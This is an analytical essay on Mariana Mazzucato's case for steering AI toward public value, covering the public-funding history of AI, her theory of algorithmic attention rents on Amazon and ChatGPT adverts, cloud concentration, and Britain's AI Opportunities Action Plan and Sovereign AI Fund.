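# Mariana Mazzucato's case for steering AI toward public value

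## What does Mazzucato argue, and does the history of AI support it?

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist at University College London, where she founded the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose in 2017. In her best-known book, *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that governments made the early, high-risk investments behind technologies such as the internet and GPS, and that private companies then kept most of the gains. In recent years she has applied this idea to AI. She wants states to direct AI toward goals chosen in public, attach conditions to their funding, and take a share of the returns.

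### Correcting markets and shaping them

Economists usually justify government action by pointing to a market failure, where markets left alone give a poor result. Basic research is the standard example. A company that pays for a discovery in physics cannot stop its competitors from using it, so it gets back only a small part of what the discovery is worth and spends less on physics than would be good for everyone. The government then pays for the research that companies leave undone, but lets companies and their customers decide what to build.

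Mazzucato thinks this gives government too small a role and brings it in too late. In a 2026 interview on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, she objected that economists treat a public good as "just a correction", when the common good should be an objective. Her alternative is market shaping, in which government sets a market's direction from the start through what it funds and buys, and on what terms, instead of repairing the results afterwards. She also thinks government can't stay neutral by keeping out. In *The Common Good Economy*, an essay she posted in June 2026 to launch her book of the same name, she argues that a deregulated economy also has a direction, but that nobody chose it in public.

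Her main instrument is the mission, a concrete public goal with a target and a date, around which government organises funding, purchasing and regulation in many sectors. According to SSIR's review of *The Common Good Economy* (2026), a commission she co-chaired in the London borough of Camden adopted the mission that everyone in the borough should have access to affordable food by 2030. She measures success by public value as well as market price. Public value is benefit to society, judged by goals that people set collectively.

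The two views are closer than she makes them sound. A carbon tax is a textbook correction of a market failure, and it also changes what energy companies try to invent. Mazzucato herself sometimes uses the language of market failure. In *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), an op-ed carried by Arab News, she and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, warned that AI platforms could degrade the quality of information. They called such harms "externalities", the standard term for a kind of market failure in which costs fall on people outside a transaction. Her approach differs mostly in timing and ambition. She would have government decide what AI is for while the market is still forming, without waiting for a measurable harm.

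### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, her case runs like this:

1. Taxpayers took the early risks. Government agencies paid for work on speech recognition, neural networks and computing long before companies could sell products built on it.
2. AI can develop in many directions. It may end up more or less centralised and more or less proprietary, depending on which companies, agencies and universities prevail while the technology takes shape.
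3. Companies left to themselves have reason to steer AI toward rent, which is income above what it takes to call forth a product, earned by controlling something others need. Her model is the way search and shopping platforms charge for access to their users' attention.
4. The state should therefore set the direction of AI, and the public should share in the returns.

The last step draws two conclusions from different premises. The case for setting a direction depends only on the claims about open paths and private incentives, so it would hold even if private companies had paid for every AI laboratory since 1950. The case for sharing the returns does depend on the history.

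Mazzucato's emphasis has changed over the years. The iPhone chapter of *The Entrepreneurial State* traces the public money behind the phone's components, including Siri, Apple's voice assistant. *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2022), written with former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger, considers AI as a whole. It opens with the funding history and says that large technology companies still benefit from public investment that began in the 1950s. It also argues that countries compete to lead in AI but give too little thought to where AI is going. Later that year, in *AI in the Common Interest*, Ramos and Mazzucato also proposed attaching conditions to public funding so that the state shares rewards as well as risks. Mazzucato and Gernone's *Governments must shape AI future* (2024) gives the fullest version of the claim that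 innovation has a direction policymakers can influence.

Then, in February 2025, Project Syndicate published two op-eds that do not rely on the history of public funding. In one, Mazzucato and Valletti accused the British government of acting as a "market fixer" and of spending billions on vaguely defined AI projects. They also proposed a windfall tax, on the ground that AI companies take their data from the open internet. In the other, which Gulf News ran as *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, Mazzucato based her argument on the power of the few companies that own the cloud computing on which AI runs. She returned to the funding argument in the 2026 book, with a firmer conclusion. In an extract, *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, Mazzucato (2026) argues that it is "both reasonable and necessary" that AI serve broad social goals, since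 taxpayers bore the early risks. She also suggests that publicly funded institutions keep a stake in the value they help to create.

### Who paid for AI?

Her detailed example is speech recognition. In the 1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme called Speech Understanding Research. According to Mazzucato, it paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute, and led to systems with "near-human levels of recognition" for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. DARPA kept investing through the 1980s and 1990s, which laid the groundwork for today's voice assistants. She adds that the agency shaped the direction and pace of the work as well as funding it. For neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI, she asserts that public money mattered early on but names no programme.

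The standard history of AI mostly supports Mazzucato on funding, although the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the idea of AI to the private sector. Claude Shannon wrote his 1950 papers on chess-playing machines at Bell Laboratories. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and companies paid the researchers they sent. But IBM soon became less interested, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. By then the Air Force had already paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 DARPA opened an office for information processing, which turned a handful of small projects into a large field, and the agency supplied most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through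 the 1990s. Across computer science and electrical engineering, federal money has made up about 70 percent of university research funding since 1976, according to the National Academies.

It is less clear that DARPA steered the research. At MIT, a project on shared computing spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with what the National Research Council calls "few specific objectives". J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified AI as a key to military command and control, but for the first ten to fifteen years the leading researchers felt essentially free from having to pursue immediate applications. The state chose a field and some very good people, then mostly left them to their work. This was bolder than filling a gap in basic research, but far from a mission with a target and a date.

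The speech programme did have a target and a date, which makes it the better test of her claim. In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed a five-year effort with measurable goals. Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, lists them in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. It only had to do this within a constrained task, using a grammar built for that task. Choosing among the sentences that such a grammar allows is far easier than following a conversation, so "near-human" overstates the result. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, list many things nobody knew how to do in 1976, including how to train statistical models on large amounts of speech and how to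 cope with noise. They date the first system to demonstrate speaker-independent recognition to 1987. DARPA's investment was also less steady than Mazzucato implies. After the five-year programme, it did not resume funding until 1984.

The programme still produced techniques of lasting value. One of its systems, Harpy, introduced beam search, a method that keeps only the most promising word sequences as it searches, and speech engineers relied on it for decades. Another, Dragon, was among the first to treat speech as a hidden statistical process. The Newell group had instead recommended combining many separate kinds of knowledge, which a third system, Hearsay, did with semi-independent modules. Many AI experts doubted that anything as simple as Dragon's statistics could represent the higher levels of language, but the statistical approach prevailed. The programme therefore succeeded partly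 because it funded a rival to the approach its planners favoured, which is stronger evidence for public funding than for public direction.

Some of the public money also went to private organizations. In *Speech Understanding Research*, Walker (1973) reported to the agency on the Stanford Research Institute's share of the work. Woods, Bates and colleagues reported to it on the share done by BBN, a private research company that Mazzucato leaves out.

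Later advances in speech recognition had more mixed public and private origins. Huang and colleagues credit them above all to statistical machine learning, backed by computing power and huge amounts of data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, helped to create and distribute shared recordings, and DARPA paid for the benchmark tests. Google and Microsoft could also learn from the billions of queries that people typed into their search engines. Huang and colleagues name researchers at the University of Toronto and at Microsoft for the use of deep neural networks in speech. Toronto is a public university, but it is Canadian, so credit for its work does not obviously belong to American taxpayers.

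*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A transformer learns which words in a passage are relevant to which others and can process them in parallel. Companies also pay for most of the computing. Shearer and Davies (2025) cite a forecast of almost $250 billion in capital spending on AI in 2025. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

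MIT's share of under $800,000 a year is tiny next to such sums, even after adjusting for sixty years of inflation, but size is a poor measure of risk. The early money went in when IBM had decided the field was not worth broad support, and in that sense Mazzucato is right that the government went first. The field was still risky when companies arrived, and investors who pay for data centres today can lose far more than DARPA ever staked.

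### What the critics dispute

Alberto Mingardi, who directs the free-market Istituto Bruno Leoni in Milan, does not deny that public money went into these technologies, but he disputes Mazzucato's account of why it did. In a profile of her published by the IMF (2020), he says she has found military spending with useful civilian spillovers, which she presents as the result of deliberate policy. He and the economist Deirdre McCloskey make the criticism at book length in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). Their criticism rests on a doubt about what officials can know. *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, a blog post by DBx (2020), quotes a draft in which they point out that bread reaches the grocery store without anyone directing it. The blogger adds that advocates of industrial policy never justify their assumption that officials would allocate resources better. Arthur Diamond, an economist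 at the University of Nebraska, told the IMF that officials are too far from the problems to follow hunches toward a breakthrough.

DARPA's record in AI is a problem for Diamond's argument, because its officials paid researchers who could follow the hunches for them. Mazzucato herself answers that the state should give the economy direction without planning it centrally, and that DARPA exists to take risks.

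Other objections concern what her case studies can prove. Karl Wennberg and Christian Sandström's collection *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State* (2022) raises them, as do McCloskey and Mingardi. One is that paying for an input is different from creating the product, so funding beam search is not the same as creating Siri. Mazzucato agrees. In *One swallow does not a summer make*, a reply to critics at the British innovation foundation Nesta, she points out that her chapter is titled "The State behind the iPhone" and does not claim that the state created it, and she calls Steve Jobs a genius. She objects that people describe only Apple as taking risks. She adds that public money went well beyond basic science, into applied research, early finance for companies and government purchasing. Her reply is fair, but it leaves her with a more modest thesis than the phrase "entrepreneurial state"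 suggests.

The objection that she selects favourable cases is harder for her to answer. Nintil's *Mingardi contra Mazzucato*, a summary of Mingardi's critique, notes that she draws heavily on the United States and passes over less successful industrial policy in Europe. The speech programme shows how much the verdict on a case can depend on when it is judged, since in 1980 the programme had lapsed without a product, but by 2014 it could be seen as the ancestor of the voice assistant. Mazzucato replies, again to Nesta, that any venture capitalist expects many failures for each success, and that public investments should be judged as a portfolio. I agree, but a venture fund has to report its return on all of its investments, and a set of case studies, even one that includes some failures, cannot provide that figure for public investment.

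That leaves the question of what would have happened without the state. When the IMF put to her the critics' case that the state is unfit to act on hunches, Mazzucato asked how it could then have spent billions on GPS long before Uber came to depend on it. Her example shows that the state funded GPS first, but not that nobody else would have done so later. Mazzucato and Gernone get closer to a real comparison by contrasting the internet, whose open design came partly from DARPA's early work, with the telephone, which government left largely to private monopolies. They note that in 1955 AT&T persuaded the federal regulator to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. But because a government body imposed the ban, the example contrasts a good public agency with one that sided with a monopolist, and a market-oriented economist could use it just as well.

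Their account of GPS also partly supports both Mingardi and Mazzucato. The Department of Defense built the system to coordinate military assets and deliberately degraded the signal for civilians, which fits Mingardi's point about spillovers. Many new products followed once the Clinton administration chose to make GPS more useful to civilians, and this supports Mazzucato's point about policy.

For AI, IBM is probably the best evidence on the missing comparison. It was rich and employed some of the field's founders, but it looked at AI around 1960 and held back. DARPA started building laboratories two years later. The National Research Council quotes Newell, who was working in the field at the time, as saying that nothing like the DARPA effort "had been in our wildest imaginings". Without DARPA's money the field would very likely have grown more slowly, though no one can say whether the delay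 would have been five years or thirty.

### Does paying for research earn a return?

Even if Mazzucato's history is entirely accurate, it doesn't follow that AI companies owe the public anything. That conclusion also needs a moral premise, roughly that whoever bears a risk should share in the reward. Mazzucato has become clearer about this gap. In her June 2026 essay, she writes that the frameworks of *The Entrepreneurial State* and *Mission Economy* (2021) are "not normative"; a government could use them to build up the arms industry as easily as to provide health care.

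The premise seems right for partners who strike a deal. It is less obviously right when DARPA paid universities and institutes for research half a century ago, for military reasons, and companies founded decades later used it. If contributing to AI is enough to earn a share, the Rockefeller Foundation, Bell Laboratories and Canadian taxpayers should also get one.

Stian Westlake, then at Nesta, made the more practical objection that the public already gets its return through taxes on companies and through consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Mazzucato replied on the Nesta site that companies avoid tax on a large scale and have used the story of the lone private innovator to lobby for lower rates. She considered consumer surplus a static measure that captures the dynamic benefits of innovation badly. She also argued that while basic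 research may benefit the whole economy, a grant or loan further downstream benefits one company, which gives the state good reason to ask for something back.

The complaint about tax avoidance is at least as much a reason to collect taxes better as to seek royalties or shares. The distinction is the stronger argument, but it weakens her use of AI's history. Much of what DARPA funded in the 1960s and 1970s was general research that anyone could later build on. She allows that the benefits of such research may spread without a special claim, though she warns that companies now patent more of it than they used to. Her case is much stronger for current government spending, such as a computing subsidy or a contract with a named AI company, because the state can still set terms before it pays.

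Her claim on behalf of the public need not depend on public funding of AI, such as DARPA's in 1971. The Tablet's *How to propel the world towards a sustainable future*, a review of the new book, stresses that billions of people supply AI with their data and content but receive none of the profits.

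## Do AI companies create value or extract rent?

Whether the public can claim a share on that ground depends partly on how AI companies earn their money. In Mazzucato's terms, a company creates value when it builds a useful tool and charges roughly what the tool costs to develop and run, and extracts value when it collects rent.

### From value extraction to "digital feudalism"

Mazzucato developed the distinction in her book *The Value of Everything* (2018). According to O'Reilly Media's *Antitrust regulators are using the wrong tools to break up Big Tech*, the book returns to the classical economists' question of which activities create value and which only levy a kind of tax on value that others have created. When a seller pays for a place at the top of a search page, Mazzucato asks who else paid for it. Most economists today start from the price and reason that if the seller pays it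 freely, the place must be worth at least that much to the seller.

Mazzucato (2019) used the term "digital feudalism" for an economy in which a few platforms collect such charges. She compared the platforms to seventeenth-century landowners, who grew rich as land prices rose, and to the robber barons who profited from scarce oil. By her account, the platforms created value at first. Amazon sold titles from small publishers, including her own first book, that a local bookshop would never have displayed. Later, she argues, Amazon and Google used their control over what people see to favour their own brands and disadvantage companies that didn't advertise.

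Mazzucato wants to change how a platform divides value among its users, its suppliers and itself. She does not object to size as such. Services that improve as more people join them tend to produce large companies, as the telephone did, and she sees no reason to think that many smaller Googles would behave better than one big one.

An obvious weakness of the feudal comparison is that shoppers, unlike serfs, can leave. In later work, she and two co-authors try to explain why shoppers stay.

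### How a ranking can earn rent

Tim O'Reilly, who founded the publisher O'Reilly Media, the economist Ilan Strauss and Mazzucato set out their theory of algorithmic attention rents in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2024. Cambridge Core's *Algorithmic Rents* (2024), which announced a public discussion of the article, sums up the theory as the idea that platforms become better able to extract rents as they grow. It works like this:

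1. Attention is scarce. Nobody can compare every kettle on Amazon.
2. People therefore rely on the order in which a platform lists things. Strauss (2024), in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, cites a finding that the part of a page people see without scrolling gets 57 percent of their viewing time.
3. The platform controls that order. It has an "organic" ranking, which sorts results by relevance without payment, but it can put paid results on top.
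4. It can make the results worse and keep its users, as long as they lose less than it would cost them in time and trouble to look elsewhere, or don't notice the loss.
5. Sellers who used to get a good place for free now have to buy one. What they pay is the algorithmic attention rent.

In a hypothetical example, a shopper would have bought the top organic result for $20, but an advert leads her to buy an equally good product for $23. Its seller pays the platform $2 for the sale. Each product costs its seller $15, and the example excludes the platform's usual commission.

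| | Without the advert | With the advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper pays | $20 | $23 | $3 worse off |
| Cheaper seller's profit | $5 | $0 | $5 worse off |
| Dearer seller's profit | $0 | $6 | $6 better off |
| Platform's advertising income | $0 | $2 | $2 better off |

The gains and losses cancel out, so the advert has created no value. It has moved $8 from the shopper and the cheaper seller to the more expensive seller and the platform. The more expensive seller gets most of it here only because nobody else bid for the place. The cheaper seller would pay up to $5 to keep the sale, and the more expensive one would pay up to $8 to take it. If they bid against each other, the more expensive seller wins at a little over $5 and the platform ends up with most of the gain. This kind of auction favours the seller with the largest margin, which is a poor guide to what the shopper wants.

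If the advertised product had been better, and worth $4 more to the shopper, she would have gained a dollar from the switch. This matters most for new products. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), an audit of Amazon's sponsored results, reports that Amazon bases its organic ranking on past clicks and purchases. A good product with no sales history therefore starts near the bottom, and an advert may be the only way to get it seen.

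The main dispute is over the fourth step. Strauss quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who argues that monopoly is unrealistic online when customers can compare prices almost instantly and switch shops with a click. In the example, a shopper who can find the $20 product with ten seconds of scrolling won't pay $23 for long. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, reply that this assumes shoppers look for cheaper products. Most people take the ranking as a sign of quality, and someone who never sees the cheaper product has no reason to leave.

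### What the Amazon research shows

The authors use Amazon as their test case. Its advertising business brought in $37.7 billion, and they argue that independent merchants have little choice but to advertise there because that is where their customers look. They treat the organic ranking as the standard and examine what happens when paid results push it down the page. Strauss reports that this displacement is the main way information on Amazon's marketplace gets worse, and that shoppers search longer and face less relevant results, lower quality and higher prices as a result.

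It is easy to confirm that adverts displace organic results. In a search for baby wipes described in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, the first four results were all adverts, and the first organic result appeared at the right-hand end of the top row.

It is harder to show that shoppers are worse off overall. Amazon creates the organic ranking, so using it as the standard assumes that it serves shoppers well. There is also evidence that shoppers notice adverts. Research led by Mingyu Joo of the University of California, Riverside, found that they tend to distrust listings marked as sponsored and often prefer to click on organic results near the top (described in Danelski, 2023). Strauss asks whether the harms he lists have anything to do with market power, and he is unsure that heavy advertising is always anticompetitive.

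Comparing paid and organic results also can't show what Amazon would do if it had to give up the adverts. In Chuan Yu's 2024 model, removing them could help both buyers and sellers if Amazon kept its commission on sales fixed, but could leave both worse off than before if Amazon were free to reset it. This partly supports Mazzucato, because it suggests that Amazon's power comes from controlling access to customers. But it also means that adverts are only one way to collect the rent, and a rule against them might just shift the charge to the commission.

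The group has published more detailed numbers for social media. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) uses purchased earnings data from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators by subscription, covering 104,719 creators in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so the paper uses earnings there as a proxy for the attention creators attract on platforms such as YouTube and Instagram. It fits a power law, in which the frequency of an income x is proportional to 1/x^α and a lower α means more inequality. Among creators whose only platform is Instagram, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. This means that, of the creators who earn more than some large sum, the share who earn more than ten times that sum rose from about one in thirteen to about one in seven.

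Recommendation algorithms that favour already popular creators would produce this pattern, but so would other things. A creator's earnings depend on attention, on how many viewers become subscribers and on how much each subscriber pays, and the study observes only the product of the three. It also relies on estimates for many of the biggest earners, who keep their income private. The study therefore describes the algorithm only as a plausible cause. Even if the algorithm were the cause, unequal earnings among creators would not show how much the platform keeps.

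*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. In its mathematical model, a platform funded by adverts sometimes shows viewers posts that aren't worth their time, because exposure encourages creators to put in more effort, which later gives viewers better things to watch. If the platform knew everyone's tastes, its choices would be the best ones for viewers. It doesn't, so its need to earn money from adverts can still distort what people see. An outsider who sees only the feed can't easily tell whether a bad recommendation is an investment in better posts.

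### Have chatbots followed the same path?

In February 2025 Mazzucato wrote that AI might repeat this history. In *Governing AI for the public interest*, she and Valletti warned of "unproductive value extraction". Her other op-ed that month, *Resisting digital feudalism* in PubAffairs Bruxelles, lists things AI companies might come to charge for, including privacy, freedom from adverts and a basic listing for a small business.

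ChatGPT carried no adverts at the time, but Mazzucato was right about where the business was heading. OpenAI launched adverts a year later, and by October 2026 more than 100,000 advertisers were using them, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion in August, less than 200 days after the launch. By early December it was $3 billion, according to remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is extrapolated from a short period that included Cyber Monday, so the rate may not last.

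She has less evidence that the adverts earn rent in her sense. OpenAI presents them as a way to pay for a free service with more than a billion weekly users. Even at the December rate, advertisers pay less than $3 a year for each of those users, and most people would probably accept a few adverts in return for a free assistant. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models, and these customers can easily stop paying if the product gets worse.

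Under the theory, a paid placement extracts rent only if it displaces a better result. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation, after which the system runs an auction and places a sponsored result. The user loses only a little attention if the answer stays the same. But if money ever changes the answer, the harm could be worse than on Amazon, because a chatbot may recommend a single kettle, with no page of results where the user could spot a cheaper one.

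In his 2024 talk, Strauss more boldly forecast that companies would have to make their chatbots worse to turn a profit. So far, chatbots have become far more capable, even as companies have added adverts. But Amazon and Google followed much the same pattern in their early years, so this is only weak evidence against his forecast so far.

Mazzucato also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of hiding their training data, the guardrails on their models and the harms their products cause. She was largely right about training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, but a novelist can't use a summary to check whether her own books were included. Mazzucato overstated the case on guardrails, because both companies publish usage policies and reports on safety tests of their major models.

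### Who controls the computing?

Mazzucato's strongest claim about AI concerns the cloud, the rented computing on which most developers depend. She argues that even if AI were free to build, someone would still have to run it on a gatekeeper's computers. She and Valletti put the combined market share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 67 percent. More recent figures are slightly lower. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives Amazon 29 percent of revenue, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, a total of 62 percent. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) gives a combined share of about 65 percent.

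Three companies with nearly two-thirds of a market are not a monopoly. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Ramzanali's figures give about 1,400 for the three, and the rest of the market adds little if it consists of small companies. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares are a rough guide to who controls AI, because they cover every use of the cloud, from payroll to video, and leave out the computers that Google and Meta use for their own models.

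But market shares can understate the power of a supplier whose customers find it hard to leave. According to a Jacobin article on the economist Cecilia Rikap, most companies and states that tried to do without the big three gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. Rikap argues that the three collect "intellectual rents" from everyone else.

### Rent or a reward for risk?

A market-oriented economist would answer that the prospect of high profits is why people take risks. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that an innovator earns a rent until others catch up. Suppose that four companies each spend $10 billion on a new kind of model and only one succeeds. The winner has to earn $40 billion to cover the cost of all four attempts, before any interest. Someone who looked only at the winner would see income of four times its costs and might call the difference rent. Mazzucato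 reasons similarly about public investments, which she asks people to judge as a portfolio, with the failures included.

Rivalry among developers also makes it hard for any of them to keep such profits. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed ones, and the price of a given level of performance had fallen steeply since 2023. A developer that charges much more than its costs for abilities that were new a year ago will lose customers to models they can download for free. Mazzucato anticipated this in *Resisting digital feudalism*, where she welcomed DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that appeared to match its rivals with much less computing power, and asked whether such efficiency might weaken the cloud companies' power over the market.

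Her side has a good reply, that the lasting advantage comes from controlling cloud computing and distribution. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the quickest profits in AI come from the demand it creates for cloud services, so cloud owners stand to gain whichever developer leads. Open-weight models need computers too. Strauss points out that companies are making money from AI on the search and social media platforms that people already use, where a rival with a better model still has to win over their users. As O'Reilly Media notes, Schumpeter himself accepted that a temporary rent can become a monopoly.

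This reply is persuasive about who has bargaining power, but it doesn't prove that the cloud companies earn rent. They are spending enormous sums on data centres and may not recover the money if demand is lower than they expect. Unlike a feudal lord's land, AI chips go out of date within a few years, so their owners have to keep replacing them. And if the three compete hard enough, cheaper models will mostly benefit customers. On present evidence, Mazzucato's case for rent is strong for Amazon's control over what shoppers see, plausible for the cloud and weak for the companies that only develop models.

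### Compulsory disclosure and audits

Better evidence would have to come from the companies, and requiring them to disclose it is the remedy that follows most directly from her theory. She and Valletti call for mandatory audits of how AI systems make money from users' attention. In *Resisting digital feudalism* she adds that governments should force platforms to disclose how they use their algorithms, and make this part of standard company reporting. She compares this to disclosure on climate change.

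An audit of Amazon could compare the price and quality of the products people buy from paid listings with those of the top organic results. For ChatGPT, an auditor could ask the same questions with adverts on and off and check whether the answers change. Outsiders can't do this properly because the system tailors adverts to each private conversation. Strauss and his co-authors had to use Patreon because other large platforms don't publish what creators earn.

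This is a modest proposal by Mazzucato's standards, and even an economist who doubts that the rents exist could support it. It would cost something to carry out. Publishing a platform's ranking rules in full would also help sellers to game them, so it would be better to show the details only to auditors. The proposal would do little by itself to change how companies behave. Amazon already labels its adverts, and they still fill the top of the page. Strauss would go further and give shoppers some control over how the platform ranks results, because he doubts that more competition would solve many of the problems. Judging by Yu's model, auditors should also check commissions, because a platform could otherwise cut back its adverts, pass the audit and charge sellers just as much.

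## How would missions and conditions steer AI, and do they work?

Audits would show how AI companies earn their money, but Mazzucato also wants governments to decide what AI is for, by setting missions and attaching conditions to the public money that companies receive. Britain has tried parts of this approach on AI since 2025, and the United States has attached conditions to billions of dollars in grants for chipmakers.

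### From a broad challenge to a dated target

Mazzucato's *Directing Growth* (2025) explains that a mission starts from a broad challenge, such as ocean pollution. Because the challenge is too vague to act on, the government turns it into a target with a deadline. Her example is a European Union goal of cutting plastic litter at sea by at least 50 percent by 2030. The government then supports projects in every sector that can contribute, which for litter might include packaging, fishing and waste collection. Boards of ministers from several departments run the mission, and unions and civil society groups help design it. Mazzucato says the government should "pick the willing" instead of picking winners. It sets the goal but leaves the "how" open so that people can try competing solutions.

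The same method could apply to AI in health care. The example below is an illustration and not one of Mazzucato's own missions, although its target is real. Doctors find many cancers too late to cure. In 2019 the National Health Service (NHS) in England set a goal of diagnosing three-quarters of cancers at an early stage by 2028, up from about half. To make this a mission for AI, the government would support work in several sectors:

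- Software companies would build tools that read scans, and hospitals would test them against radiologists.
- Hospitals would get more scanners and staff, because a fast reading helps little if the patient then waits two months for a biopsy.
- The NHS would let approved researchers use patient records, under privacy rules that patients had helped to write.
- Employers would give people time off for screening.

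A target like this can also show that AI is the wrong tool, even where a government that only wanted more AI in hospitals would see progress. Suppose that software reads 2.4 million chest X-rays a year and wrongly flags one more X-ray in every hundred than doctors would. Another 24,000 people then need follow-up scans, and some patients who do have cancer wait longer.

### Purchasing, conditions, public AI and a windfall tax

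The state can pay for such projects by buying their products, which gives a young company a customer. It can also offer grants and loans with conditions. Mazzucato reports that KfW, Germany's public development bank, required steelmakers to commit to cutting carbon in return for loans. British support for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine came with provisions to keep prices affordable and limit profits during the pandemic. The state and the university had a lot of bargaining power because Oxford had invented the vaccine and the government was ordering doses in advance. AstraZeneca also knew that the limit on its profits was temporary.

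For AI, Mazzucato and Valletti also want public infrastructure, meaning computers, data and models that people can use without depending on a large technology company. Their op-ed in Arab News uses EuroStack as a template. EuroStack is a proposal for Europe to build its own supply chain, from chips to software, and its authors estimate it would cost about €300 billion over ten years. Mazzucato and Valletti would start by connecting existing assets, without necessarily replacing everything that Big Tech provides.

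A public model can cost far less than that. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, documented training data and published training methods. Researchers can check what went into it, which they can't do with ChatGPT. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and a hospital that wants the most accurate tool won't choose it just for being public. Others are funding the conditions for open AI instead of a single model. France and eight other countries back Current AI, a foundation that funds open-source projects and model audits, according to Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025).

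Mazzucato and Valletti would use their windfall tax to help pay for open-source AI. They set no rate and don't define the windfall, which is a serious gap. A tax on profits would miss AI developers that lose money and fall mostly on cloud and advertising companies. A tax on revenue would be easier to collect. Britain already takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. This tax raises about £800 million a year, and Britain could extend it to chatbots. But companies would expect to pay it every year and plan accordingly, whereas a true windfall tax is attractive because it falls on gains already made and so discourages nothing. And if the tax is justified because AI companies took their data from the internet, any novelists whose books helped to make a model valuable have a stronger claim to the money than a public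 laboratory does.

### What Britain did

The op-ed by Mazzucato and Valletti was a response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a set of 50 recommendations that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. The government promised to expand public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030 and to use AI throughout public services. Mazzucato and Valletti objected that the plan lacked clear objectives, that public bodies usually give technology companies lucrative deals without conditions, and that "crucial infrastructure" could end up in foreign hands. They cited the NHS's deal with Palantir, an American data company, as the kind of deal to avoid. They wanted the state to be an "investor of first resort" for smaller British companies. They even thought it worth considering whether to reverse Google's 2014 purchase of the London AI company DeepMind.

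They were half right about the objectives. The plan set a numerical target and a deadline for computing capacity, and the government has moved fast. British AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* infographic (2026), and the target for 2030 is 420. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) But a mission needs a goal for outcomes, and computing capacity is an input. DSIT's review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), reports that the department has met 38 of the 50 commitments and that a third of NHS chest X-rays are now AI-assisted. The X-ray figure measures how often doctors use AI, not how many cancers they catch early. The review comes closer to an outcome in reporting that the NHS is using AI to halve treatment times for stroke patients. Progress was slower on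 regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026).

The review also credits five "AI Growth Zones", where the government makes it easier to build data centres, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. That is nearly £1.9 million per job. Data centres need few workers once they are running, so the public would have to benefit in some other way, perhaps through a share of the computing time. DSIT mentions energy discounts for zones in Scotland and north-east England, but does not mention requiring any benefit of this kind in return.

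In April 2026 the government launched the Sovereign AI Fund, with £500 million to invest in British AI companies. This looks like the investor that Mazzucato and Valletti had asked for. But in July, Darling's *Who owns the future?* reported that more than a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions, so it could not stop a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a technology giant. Darling argues for more public control of AI, and his organisation obtained the figures through freedom of information requests, but the fund's choices are easy to see. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists the drug developer Isomorphic Labs among the first recipients. Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind and has the same American parent company as Google. In November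 the fund backed Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Medicines and military systems may both be worth funding, but it is hard to see which public goal connects them.

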